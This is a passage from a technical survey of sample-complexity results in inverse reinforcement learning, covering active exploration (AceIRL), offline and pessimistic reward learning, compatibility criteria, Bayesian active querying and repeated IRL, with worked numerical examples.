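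### Demonstrations from less skilled experts

An optimal expert's behavior shows that the actions it avoids are no better than its own, but not how much worse they are, so A in the formula can take any value up to about H. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a second, less skilled expert can supply some of this missing information if the learner knows a limit ξ on how much worse that expert performs from any state. Its example is racing teams, which employ test drivers and newcomers as well as professionals.

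Suppose a test driver loses at most 1 point compared with the professional, and always takes a certain corner wide, which the professional never does. Then taking the corner wide can lose at most 1 point. Without the test driver, the limit in the running example would be 50. A second expert like this helps only where it acts differently from the first, and the limit is looser if it takes that different action only some of the time.

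The smaller feasible set requires more labels. For an optimal expert, the learner only has to know which actions it takes, but for the others it also has to estimate how often they take them. Let π_min be, roughly, the smallest probability with which a less skilled expert takes its actions. If ξ is less than π_min, the extra requirement in the worst case is of order

(ξ/π_min)²·|S|·log(1/δ)/(π_min·ε²)

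labels from each less skilled expert. With ξ = 0.1, π_min = 1/4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the running example needs about 19,000, which is still tiny compared with the 10 billion samples for the dynamics. Uniform sampling is again optimal in the worst case when ξ is at most π_min, up to constants and logarithms. For weaker experts, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its suboptimality, and the learner keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. The set always shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the share of time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs that the earlier demonstrators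 visited.

For example, if the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one is at other pairs 20% of the time, the limit has to be below 0.002 per step. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs, so the average reward per pair in the running example is 0.0025 and the condition is less strict than it seems. They also prove that the remaining rewards nearly fit the unseen optimal policy if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like that policy and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. These results assume the demonstrators' behaviour is known exactly, so they include no sample sizes. A constant reward also stays in the set however many demonstrators the learner adds, so the learner still needs a separate rule to avoid choosing it.

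## Recovering rewards by exploring an unknown environment

With a generative model, a learner can sample any state and action, but most real environments don't allow that. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to find its way to a room before it can learn where the doors lead or ask what the expert would do there. Lindner and colleagues developed AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for this situation. By their account, it was the first active method to bound the number of samples without needing a generative model.

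The learner starts every episode in the same state and knows neither the transition probabilities nor the expert's policy. At each step it chooses an action, observes the next state and receives the expert's action for the current state. Each step counts as one sample, so an episode contains H samples.

### The four paths

In their example, the learner stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. The expert recommends the path to a carrot, although another leads to a treasure. If both paths are equally easy, the carrot must be worth at least as much to the expert as the treasure. But suppose the path to the carrot succeeds 90% of the time and the path to the treasure only 10%. The treasure could then be worth up to nine carrots, and the expert would still give the same advice.

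The advice alone therefore doesn't determine which rewards are feasible. The learner also has to walk the paths, including those the expert advises against.

### What counts as success

The learner estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy, and computes a feasible reward set from the estimates. To judge an estimated reward, Lindner and colleagues plan with it in the estimated environment, run the resulting policy in the real one, and measure its suboptimality under a truly feasible reward. Here ε is again a suboptimality. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

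- For every truly feasible reward, the estimated set contains a reward whose policy loses at most ε.
- For every reward in the estimated set, there is a truly feasible reward under which its policy loses at most ε.

They compare the conditions to recall and precision. The recall condition ensures that the learner doesn't miss a possible reward, and the precision condition is meant to stop it from keeping spurious ones. Both concern the reward earned from the start state, so a state that is almost impossible to reach hardly matters, whereas the Hausdorff distance between rewards weights every state equally.

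### Deciding where to go next

AceIRL keeps a confidence width for every state s, action a and step h, with steps numbered from 0:

C_h(s, a) = (H − h)·R_max·min{1, 2√(2ℓ/n_h(s, a))}.

R_max is the largest reward per step, n_h(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h, and ℓ is a logarithmic term. A true reward and its estimate should differ by at most this width. The same count is used for errors in both the dynamics and the expert's policy because each visit supplies a transition and an expert label.

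The widths shrink slowly. In the running example with δ = 5%, a width stays at its maximum for about the first 200 visits, and the width at the first step takes roughly 870,000 visits to fall from 50 to 1.

An uncertain reward matters only if the learner can reach it, so AceIRL carries the widths back to the start state:

E_h(s, a) = min{ (H − h)·R_max, C_h(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)·max E_{h+1}(s′, a′) }.

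The sum is over next states s′, weighted by their estimated probabilities P̂, the maximum is over the next action a′, and E_H is 0. The learner can stop once 4E₀ is at most ε for every action in the start state. The factor of 4 accounts for the errors from evaluating two policies, each with estimated dynamics and an estimated reward.

This recursion has the same form as the one for the best achievable total reward, with C in place of the reward. The simple strategy, AceIRL Greedy, takes advantage of this:

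1. Find the policy that collects the most uncertainty in the estimated environment, using any planning algorithm.
2. Follow it for a batch of N_E episodes and record the transitions and the expert's actions.
3. Update the estimates and widths, and repeat until the stopping condition holds.

In a batch of 50 episodes, however, the greedy learner goes to the same uncertain places 50 times, even if a few visits would be enough. The full version of AceIRL predicts how often each exploration policy would visit each state and action during the batch, adds these visits to the current counts, and calculates how wide the intervals would then be. It chooses the policy that would leave the smallest error bound.

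The greedy learner also explores regions that no sensible policy would enter. To avoid this, the full version uses any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to pick one reward from the estimated feasible set. It keeps only policies whose value under that reward falls short of the best by at most ten times the current error bound. It then considers only the uncertainty that one of these policies could encounter. Choosing the exploration policy is still a convex optimisation problem, but the learner has to solve it again for every batch.

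### What the theorems guarantee

AceIRL Greedy needs on the order of

H⁵R_max²|S||A|/ε²

samples, the same as uniform sampling with a generative model. The proof first bounds the number of episodes, which is of order H⁴R_max²|S||A|/ε². In the running example, this is 2.5 billion episodes or 125 billion samples.

The proof compares a lower and an upper limit on the sum of the widths along the learner's path. Until the learner stops, the widths add up to at least a constant times ε in each episode, and therefore to at least order εT over T episodes. But each width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the sum over T episodes can be at most about H²R_max√(|S||A|T). Both limits can hold only while T is below the bound on the number of episodes, so the learner must stop by then.

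If the expert is deterministic, nearly all of these samples are used to learn the dynamics, as with uniform sampling. The theorem therefore mainly concerns the number of environment steps, not the expert's effort.

For the full version, Lindner and colleagues give the smaller of the bound above and

H⁴R_max²|S||A|·ε_prev²/(Δ²ε²)

samples. As in TRAVEL's bound, ε_prev is the error bound one round before the end, and a suboptimality gap is how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state. Δ is the smallest gap over all states, actions and steps. A large gap makes the best action easier to identify, so the learner can tolerate wider intervals.

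As printed, though, the minimum includes the best actions, whose gap is zero, so the second bound is infinite. The proof has the same problem because it requires every width to be smaller than a multiple of the corresponding gap. If the minimum could leave out the best actions, a gap of 1 and a final round that halved the error would give about 10 billion samples in the running example instead of 125 billion. The printed proof doesn't establish this, so the evidence for the full strategy comes from experiments.

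### AceIRL in simulation

The test version of Four Paths has 41 states, with ten on each path and one in the centre. Each of the four actions fails with its own probability, drawn at random between 0 and 30%, and a failure moves the learner in the opposite direction. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the end of one path. In Double Chain, the learner starts in the middle of a row of 31 states, slips 10% of the time and receives a reward only at one end. Both environments have a horizon of H = 20.

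The other three tasks have H = 10. One uses random environments with 9 states and 4 actions, and the other two are the small chain and the grid with an obstacle that Metelli and colleagues used to test TRAVEL. The expert was deterministic, and AceIRL used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to pick a reward.

Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring the learned policy's suboptimality below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. The table gives averages over 50 runs. Uniform sampling and TRAVEL had a generative model, while the other three methods had to explore the environment. Random exploration and uniform sampling each have one result, which applies to all batch sizes.

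| Environment and batch size | Uniform sampling | TRAVEL | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths, 50 episodes | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths, 100 episodes | 1,900 | 2,000 | 17,840 | 32,760 | 14,080 |
| Four Paths, 200 episodes | 1,900 | 4,000 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain, 50 episodes | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
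| Double Chain, 100 episodes | 1,980 | 2,000 | 23,640 | 22,200 | 15,440 |
| Double Chain, 200 episodes | 1,980 | 4,000 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 |
| Random environments, 1 episode | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain, 1 episode | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid, 1 episode | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

With small batches, the full version needed about 40% fewer samples than random exploration on Four Paths and about half as many on Double Chain. With batches of 200 episodes, its advantage on Four Paths was within the margin of error. The greedy version did worse than random exploration on Four Paths at every batch size, even though it has the same worst-case guarantee as the full version. In the random environments and the grid, where every state is easy to reach, how the learner explored made little difference.

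The worst-case bounds for exploring and for using a generative model are equal, but in practice having to walk was a real handicap. On Four Paths and Double Chain, the full version needed about six times as many samples as uniform sampling. (TRAVEL's results for batches of 100 and 200 episodes are just the size of its first batch.)

A 40% loss is a lenient target, though Lindner and colleagues report similar conclusions for other thresholds. The experiments also measure when the policy becomes good, not when AceIRL could verify this. The best policy on Four Paths earns at most 10 points, so the target allows a loss of up to 4. For ε = 4, the theorem gives about 33 million samples, compared with 10,780 in the experiment.

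Predicting the next reduction in uncertainty can also help in reward-free exploration, where there is no expert and the learner has to learn the dynamics well enough to plan for any reward it might receive later. Lindner and colleagues adapted their method to this problem and tested it on Double Chain. With large batches, it did significantly better than reward-free UCRL, an earlier algorithm that works much like AceIRL Greedy.

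### A criterion that ignores the dynamics

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) points out a gap in AceIRL's proof. The proof bounds the error in the dynamics for one value function at a time, but the feasible set involves all value functions at once. Closing the gap multiplies the bound by |S|, to order H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² episodes, or 250 billion in the running example. The bound also omits a smaller term for stochastic experts, whose rare actions take many labels to discover.

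A deeper problem with the success criterion is that, as Zhao and colleagues prove, the error is zero whenever the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, no matter how wrong its estimate of the dynamics is.

In the previous section's environment with the states Left and Right, the expert switches in Left and stays in Right because Right is the better state. Suppose the learner knows this policy but has the effects of the two actions reversed. It will think the expert wants to be in Left, and a reward of 1 for Left fits everything it believes. Planning with this reward in the mistaken model produces the expert's actions, so the error under the criterion is zero. But if the learner plans with the same reward after its model is corrected, it will go to Left, the worse state.

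As printed, the precision condition can't detect the mistake, because it always holds. The zero reward is always truly feasible, and every policy is optimal under it.

If a deterministic expert labels every state at every step, the learner therefore meets the criterion without learning the dynamics. A cloned policy would work just as well in that environment. The dynamics matter when the reward is meant for use in another environment.

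Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter measure. Every feasible reward comes from a value function V and a set of shortfalls A, so they pair each true reward with the estimated reward that has the same V and A. They compare how much reward a policy would collect from each step onwards under each of the two, averaged over the states the policy reaches. The difference must be at most ε for every pair and every policy.

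Their algorithm RLE (Reward Learning with Exploration) first explores, without using the expert's feedback, to find a mixture of policies that covers whatever any policy could reach. It then runs this mixture to collect transitions and expert feedback, and estimates the rewards from them. It uses on the order of H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² episodes, the same as the corrected bound for AceIRL, but under the stricter measure.

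The theorem holds only when ε is at most 1/(H⁹(|S||A|)⁶), which is about 10⁻³¹ in the running example. It therefore establishes a rate but can't be used as an estimate for any realistic target error. Zhao and colleagues also prove that every learner needs on the order of H³|S||A|·min{|S|, |A|}/ε² episodes in the worst case, or 200 million in the running example with ε = 1.

RLE also makes its reward estimates pessimistic by subtracting a penalty, larger for actions with less data, so that each estimate is very likely no higher than the true reward. A policy's true value is then at least as high as its estimated value. If the estimate also undervalues an optimal policy by at most ε, the policy that is best under the estimate is at most ε worse than optimal.

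### Rewards from fixed data

Often the learner has only a log of past behaviour and can't explore. The other algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism), applies the same penalty to a fixed set of trajectories. These may come from the expert or from another policy, with expert feedback added at each step. The feedback can be the expert's action or a yes-or-no answer on whether the expert might have taken the recorded action. With yes-or-no feedback, the bound no longer depends on how rare the expert's rarest action is.

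When the trajectories come from the expert itself, RLP needs on the order of H³|S|²/ε² of them to recover all the rewards accurately along the expert's path. That is 1.25 billion in the running example, compared with 250,000 for cloning when the expert may use a separate policy at each step. One factor of |S| comes from covering all feasible rewards at once. About 12.5 million trajectories are enough to recover only the reward for one particular V and A.

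When the data come from another policy, the bound is H⁴|S|²C*/ε². C* compares how often the policy of interest visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data, averaged over states and steps. It is infinite if that policy ever takes an action that is missing from the data. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H²|S|C*·min{|S|, |A|}/ε², so no algorithm can avoid a dependence on C*.

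An action that never appears in the data gets a penalty of order H. If all the data come from the expert, the estimated reward therefore mostly penalizes actions the expert didn't take.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, examine what a learner could identify even with unlimited data of this kind. They consider a deterministic expert and call a reward feasible if the expert's policy has the highest expected return from the start of the episode. The usual definition also requires the policy to be optimal in states the expert never reaches, and a learner can't tell from logs of the expert's behaviour what it would do there.

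Even under the weaker requirement, the set still isn't learnable. Whether the expert's choice was optimal depends on where the other actions would have led, and if the data include none of those actions, they could have led anywhere. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that the learner can identify. The smaller one contains the rewards feasible under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the larger one contains those feasible under at least one. They prove that no learnable sets bound the feasible set more tightly.

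Suppose the data show only the expert walking to the carrot:

- A reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others is certainly feasible.
- A reward under which the treasure is worth five carrots is possible but uncertain, since it depends on how hard the treasure is to reach.
- A reward that pays more for some other action than for the expert's at the very last step is impossible, because no later reward could compensate.

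Even a reward given only for time spent at the carrot is uncertain, because the data don't rule out that one of the untried paths is a shortcut to the carrot.

The certain rewards are of limited use if the expert supplied all the data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in every state the expert visits, each of these rewards gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's. The two actions would then have the same future, so only the immediate reward could make the expert's choice better.

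This excludes any reward in which the expert gives something up now for a later benefit. If a driver pays a toll to use a fast motorway, a learner that has never seen where the free road goes can't be certain of any reward that includes the toll. Once it knows that the free road leads somewhere else, it can be certain of some rewards that include the toll. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that with expert data alone, inverse reinforcement learning comes close to behaviour cloning and has the same limits.

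They therefore assume a second data set from a more exploratory policy, which also takes the expert's actions at least occasionally. Their first algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets of rewards. It needs enough expert trajectories to include every state the expert visits at each step, and this number doesn't depend on ε. If the rarest of these visits happens in one episode in 1,000, about 3,000 trajectories are enough for δ = 5%, up to logarithmic factors. IRLO also needs at most on the order of H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² exploratory trajectories, plus a term that depends on the rarest action in those data. ε limits the average difference in reward at each step, added up over the episode and divided by the largest reward.

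With limited data, IRLO's smaller set may contain a reward that isn't feasible. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers all the dynamics within a confidence region. With probability at least 1 − δ, its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains every feasible reward. This guarantee adds a term of order H⁶|S|/(ρε²) to the number of exploratory trajectories, where ρ is the smallest probability with which these data contain any of the expert's actions at a given state and step. In the running example, with ρ = 1/1,000, the added term is about 10¹⁵ trajectories.

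Since both sets are infinite, the algorithms test one candidate reward at a time instead of listing them all. PIRLO can check the output of another inverse reinforcement learning method and classify it as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with rewards that people can interpret. They leave lower bounds for their setting to future work, so it isn't known how much these numbers could be reduced.

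### When there are too many states

All of these bounds grow with the number of states. A common remedy in reinforcement learning is to assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the learner knows d features of every state and action, and the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of those features.

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues show that this structure isn't enough for learning the feasible set, because any algorithm needs on the order of |S| expert labels in the worst case, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state.

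A one-step task with a million equally likely starting states shows why. Every state offers the same two actions, x and y, with the same features, so each action's reward must be the same in every state. If the expert always takes x, any reward function that gives x at least as much reward as y is feasible. But if the expert takes y in even one state, only reward functions that give both actions equal reward are feasible. One label can therefore shrink the feasible set drastically, and the learner has to search much of the state space to rule out an exception.

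The difficulty comes entirely from learning the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues needs about H⁵d²/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. For d = 10, H = 50 and ε = 1, this is about 31 billion episodes.

In the one-step task, the exception hardly affects the expert's performance. With a reward of 1 for x and 0 for y, the expert loses a millionth of a point on average. The feasible set excludes this reward completely, although it explains the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure the compatibility of a reward r by how much the expert would lose under it,

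J*(r) − J^E(r),

where J*(r) is the most that any policy could earn under r and J^E(r) is what the expert earns. Feasible rewards are those with a loss of zero.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, uses a fixed set of expert demonstrations and explores the environment by itself. It works in three steps:

1. Explore without a reward until the data are good enough to plan for any reward.
2. For a candidate reward, estimate J* from the exploration data and J^E from the demonstrations.
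3. Accept the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

The learner now needs to know only how much reward the expert collects on average, not what the expert does in every state. With N demonstrations, the error in estimating this average for a single candidate reward is of order H/√N. When H = 50, about 2,500 demonstrations are enough for an error of 1, regardless of the number of states. In linear processes, the amount of exploration needed doesn't depend on the number of states either.

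In small environments without this structure, CATY-IRL needs on the order of

H³|S||A|·(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε²

episodes of exploration, or about 5 billion in the running example. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for reward-free exploration, which raises the best earlier one by a factor of H. In the worst case, then, testing whether rewards fit the expert takes as much exploration as preparing to plan for any reward without an expert.

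Inverse reinforcement learning is still ambiguous under compatibility. The zero reward is still compatible with every expert, and now sufficiently small rewards are too. If a reward function stays between -0.01 and 0.01, no policy can lose more than 1 point in 50 steps, so the function passes a threshold of 1. The threshold is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the reward being tested.

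## Choosing demonstrations with a prior over rewards

Every reward in the feasible set explains the expert's behaviour equally well, even if it looks odd to a person. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning adds a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each reward is before the learner has seen any behaviour. The learner updates this distribution after each demonstration and can use it to decide where the expert should act next and when to stop.

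AceIRL needs no prior but has to explore the environment. The learners in this section already know the dynamics, so their sample complexity includes only the single labels or whole demonstrations that the expert provides.

### Updating beliefs about the reward

The update requires a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward, and the usual model allows for errors. Let Q_r(s, a) be the expected total under reward r if the expert takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The expert chooses a with a probability proportional to

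e^(βQ_r(s, a)),

where β measures the expert's reliability. An expert with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large β is almost always optimal. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an expert with that reward would have taken all the recorded actions.

Suppose the expert wants either the carrot or the treasure, each with a prior probability of 50%, and β = 2. The learner can ask for one action in any of three places:

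- At a fork, the carrot is to the left and the treasure to the right. A wrong turn costs 1 point.
- In a corridor, both are to the left. A wrong turn costs 1 point if the expert wants the carrot and 3 if it wants the treasure.
- In a locked cell, four actions are available and none has any effect.

If the expert goes left at the fork, the probability of the carrot rises from 50% to 88%. Three such answers raise it to 99.8%, and a contrary answer cancels one of them. A single wrong label therefore doesn't permanently rule out the true reward, as it can in STAGGER.

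The expert's errors are also informative. A learner that knows β can infer how much worse a wrong action is from how often the expert takes it, which it cannot do with an optimal expert.

### Expected information gain

Before asking, the learner can calculate how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward on average. This expected information gain equals the entropy of the expert's answer minus the part of that entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward:

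gain(s) = H(answer in s) − E_r[ H(answer in s, given r) ].

H(…) here stands for entropy in bits, not the horizon.

| Place | Chance of "left" if carrot | Chance of "left" if treasure | Entropy of the answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 88% | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Cell | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 0 |

The fork is the best place to ask the expert. The answer is least predictable at the cell, but only because the expert chooses at random there.

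The ranking can change if the expert demonstrates a whole episode. If the corridor leads to the fork, a demonstration that starts in the corridor usually shows the expert's choice in both places. Its expected gain is about 0.50 bits, even if a wrong turn in the corridor ends the episode.

### Earlier rules for choosing a state

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced active queries to this field. For each state, the learner calculates how widely the expert's action probabilities vary across the plausible rewards, then queries the expert in the state where they vary most. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, this method needed about a third as many labels as choosing states at random. It had no apparent advantage on a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own reward. Any policy can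 be optimal under such rewards, so the learner can infer little about other states from the expert's answer in one.

The rule can also waste questions on states where the best action is already clear but the size of its advantage is not. ActiveVaR, the method in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), instead takes the best policy for the most probable reward and calculates its loss from each state under many plausible rewards. It asks about the state where a high percentile of this loss, such as the 95th, is largest, and stops once that value is below a chosen threshold.

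A loss can come from a mistake much later in the episode, though. If a wrong choice loses 4 points in one state and 20 in the next, the possible loss is 24 points starting from the earlier state and 20 starting from the later one. ActiveVaR therefore queries the earlier state, although a label in the later one would prevent far more of the loss.

Neither paper bounds the number of labels. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do so for a list of B candidate rewards. Their learner generally asks about the state where the candidates' weighted vote on the best action is closest to a tie. If each candidate has one optimal action per state, the learner identifies the correct candidate with probability 1 − δ after

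(1/λ)·log(B/δ)

labels, where λ depends on the noise and on how evenly the questions can split the candidates. Take 500 candidates, two actions, an expert that errs 10% of the time and a learner that cautiously assumes 20%. At best, λ is then about 0.09, which gives about 100 labels for δ = 5%. In simulations with 500 candidates, the learner needed only about 10 labels in a driving task with almost 17,000 states.

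The theorem also requires that a chain of states connect any two states, with only one candidate changing its preferred action at each step. A list that allows every possible policy violates this condition. Melo and Lopes expect choosing states to help only negligibly in that case, which agrees with the result on the 10 × 10 grid.

### Aiming for a nearly optimal policy

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that needs neither a list of candidates nor a chain condition. They call it the first guarantee of its kind for noisy demonstrations, although the 2013 theorem also allowed noisy labels. PAC ("probably approximately correct") here means that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is at most ε worse than the optimal policy. Because the comparison is with the optimal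 policy, the learner can outperform its error-prone expert.

In each round, the learner picks a start state and the expert demonstrates from there. Bajgar and colleagues argue that people find it more natural to drive in a simulator for a while than to label unrelated snapshots.

A learner that asks for the demonstration that reveals most about its policy's total loss can get stuck with a policy it knows is suboptimal. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while one of two others earns 50 and the other loses 100, and the learner doesn't know which of the two is which. It plays safe, so it knows that it is losing exactly 50 points. Because it is already certain of the loss, it would never ask which action earns the 50.

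Their criterion, PAC-EIG, therefore compares individual actions. Rewards are discounted, and H is the effective horizon:

1. Draw many samples of the action values from the posterior.
2. In each state, provisionally choose the action that is most likely to be optimal.
3. For every alternative action, sort the samples into three classes. The alternative is no better than the chosen action, better by less than ε/H, or better by at least ε/H.
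4. For each possible start state, simulate the expert and estimate how much a demonstration would reveal about these classes.
5. Request a demonstration from the best start state and update the posterior. Repeat until the PAC condition holds.

The threshold is ε/H because a policy that loses less than this at every step loses less than ε in total. Once an alternative is clearly worse, the learner does not need to measure how much worse it is. Bajgar and colleagues offer a second criterion, Reward-EIG, for cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself, such as studying what motivates an animal.

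### The bound on demonstrations

The proof shows that some question is always informative until the learner reaches its target. If no policy meets the PAC condition, then in some state the provisional action is worse than the best one by at least ε/H with probability at least δ/|S|. Some alternative action is then that much better with probability at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)). But the provisional action is also optimal with probability at least 1/|A|, because the learner chose the action most likely to be optimal. The expert would answer differently in these two cases, so its answer must provide a minimum amount of information.

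The learner's initial uncertainty about all the classes is at most ln 3·|S||A|(|A| − 1). Dividing this by the minimum gain per demonstration bounds the expected number of demonstrations by

4 ln 3·|S|²|A|³(|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−βε/H))²).

In the running example with β = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 10¹³ demonstrations. Even for an expert that never errs, it is 4.6 billion, although 100 labels would then be enough to fill the table. The bound is loose because it assumes the smallest possible gain every time. It also treats a whole trajectory as no more informative than one label, since an episode might end after a single step.

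The theorem shows that the learner can't get stuck, assuming finitely many states and actions, known dynamics and a known β. The 1 − δ is a probability under the learner's own beliefs, so a prior that practically excludes the true reward can lead the learner to stop early with a bad policy.

In 2023, Kweon and others proposed the only earlier criterion designed for whole trajectories. It adds up the entropy of the expert's predicted actions along the path, so it favours places like a locked cell. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" state that has no exit. With this criterion, the learner requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing useful. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

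Another experiment tested single labels on a 10 × 10 grid with a random reward in every cell and only two possible start states. A version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero suboptimality within 50 labels. It also met the PAC condition for ε = δ = 0.1. The theorem's formula for unweighted PAC-EIG gives about 9 trillion labels for that condition. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR, so the advantage came from giving little weight to cells the policy rarely visits. On an 8 × 8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new criteria.

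Sampling the posterior took up to five minutes per question, even on these small grids. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with a neural network that estimates a distribution over action values. The method can learn from raw pixels, and the paper also applies it to active learning, including on Atari games.

### Changing the task instead of the state

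No choice of start states in one environment can determine the reward completely. In the formula for the feasible set, the reward contains the term V(s) − E[V(s′)], where V can be any function. Changing V shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choices of an optimal or noisy expert. Two rewards that differ only in V therefore keep their relative probability from the prior, however many demonstrations the learner collects.

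The ambiguity is harmless until the dynamics change. Each action may then lead to a different state, and the term no longer cancels out. In the earlier example with the states Left and Right, if the actions in Left swapped effects, a single label from an optimal expert would distinguish the reward for being in Right from the penalty reward.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that faces many tasks with the same person. The person's hidden reward depends only on the state and never changes. Each task has its own dynamics and adds its own reward, and the learner knows both. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parking in a space, while the hidden reward is for not boxing in the neighbours. The person always acts optimally for the sum of the hidden and task rewards.

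If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In every state, it offers a choice between staying there forever and moving to a reference state worth 0. Suppose a state has a hidden reward of 0.3. The person stays, so the reward is at least 0. The learner then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each step spent in the state, and the person leaves. When the learner subtracts 0.25 instead, the person stays, so the hidden reward is between 0.25 and 0.5.

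The search runs in all states at once, so on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within ε, however many states there are. For rewards between −1 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, 7 demonstrations are enough. But each demonstration here reveals the person's choice in every state. With 100 states, 7 demonstrations contain 693 separate answers.

Charges alone aren't always enough to identify the reward. If the dynamics stay fixed, different policies must also lead to sufficiently different mixes of states. For example, if actions have no effect, the learner can't learn anything about the reward from any charge.

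### When the learner can't choose the tasks

Usually the learner does not choose its tasks. In the second protocol of Amin and colleagues, the learner sees each new task and proposes a policy. The person accepts the policy if its average loss per step is at most ε. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the optimal policy. The sample complexity is the total number of mistakes over any sequence of tasks, even one designed to mislead the learner.

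The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and plans with the reward at its centre. After a mistake, it knows that the person's policy is better than its own, whereas the central reward implied that it wasn't. It discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller one. If d numbers describe the reward, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))) each time. A small region around the true reward always survives, so the learner makes at most

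2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is of order d² log(d/ε). With 100 states, d is 99 because the reference state's reward is fixed. A loss of 1 point over 50 steps corresponds to ε = 0.02, and the bound is then about 150,000 mistakes.

Every learner makes at least order d·log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, or about 100 in this example. In the proof, an adversary tests one state at a time and sets a charge in the middle of the range where that state's reward could still lie. The learner has about an even chance of being wrong, and the answer halves the range for only that state. A learner that designs its own tasks can test all the states together, which avoids the factor of d.

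A learner can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can keep copying the first demonstration and never learn why the person acts that way. If the person gives only a single trajectory after each mistake, starting from the state where the learner went wrong, the upper bound on the number of mistakes rises to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

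Villin and colleagues both let the learner choose environments and allow the expert to make mistakes. The learner chooses from a fixed list, such as different road conditions in a driving simulator, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first goes through the whole list, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to judge which environments would be informative. After that, it picks the environment where the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The initial phase required by the theorem can be long, but a much shorter one worked in experiments, where the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The learner can't identify parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any listed environment, and not knowing them can cause losses in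 environments outside the list.
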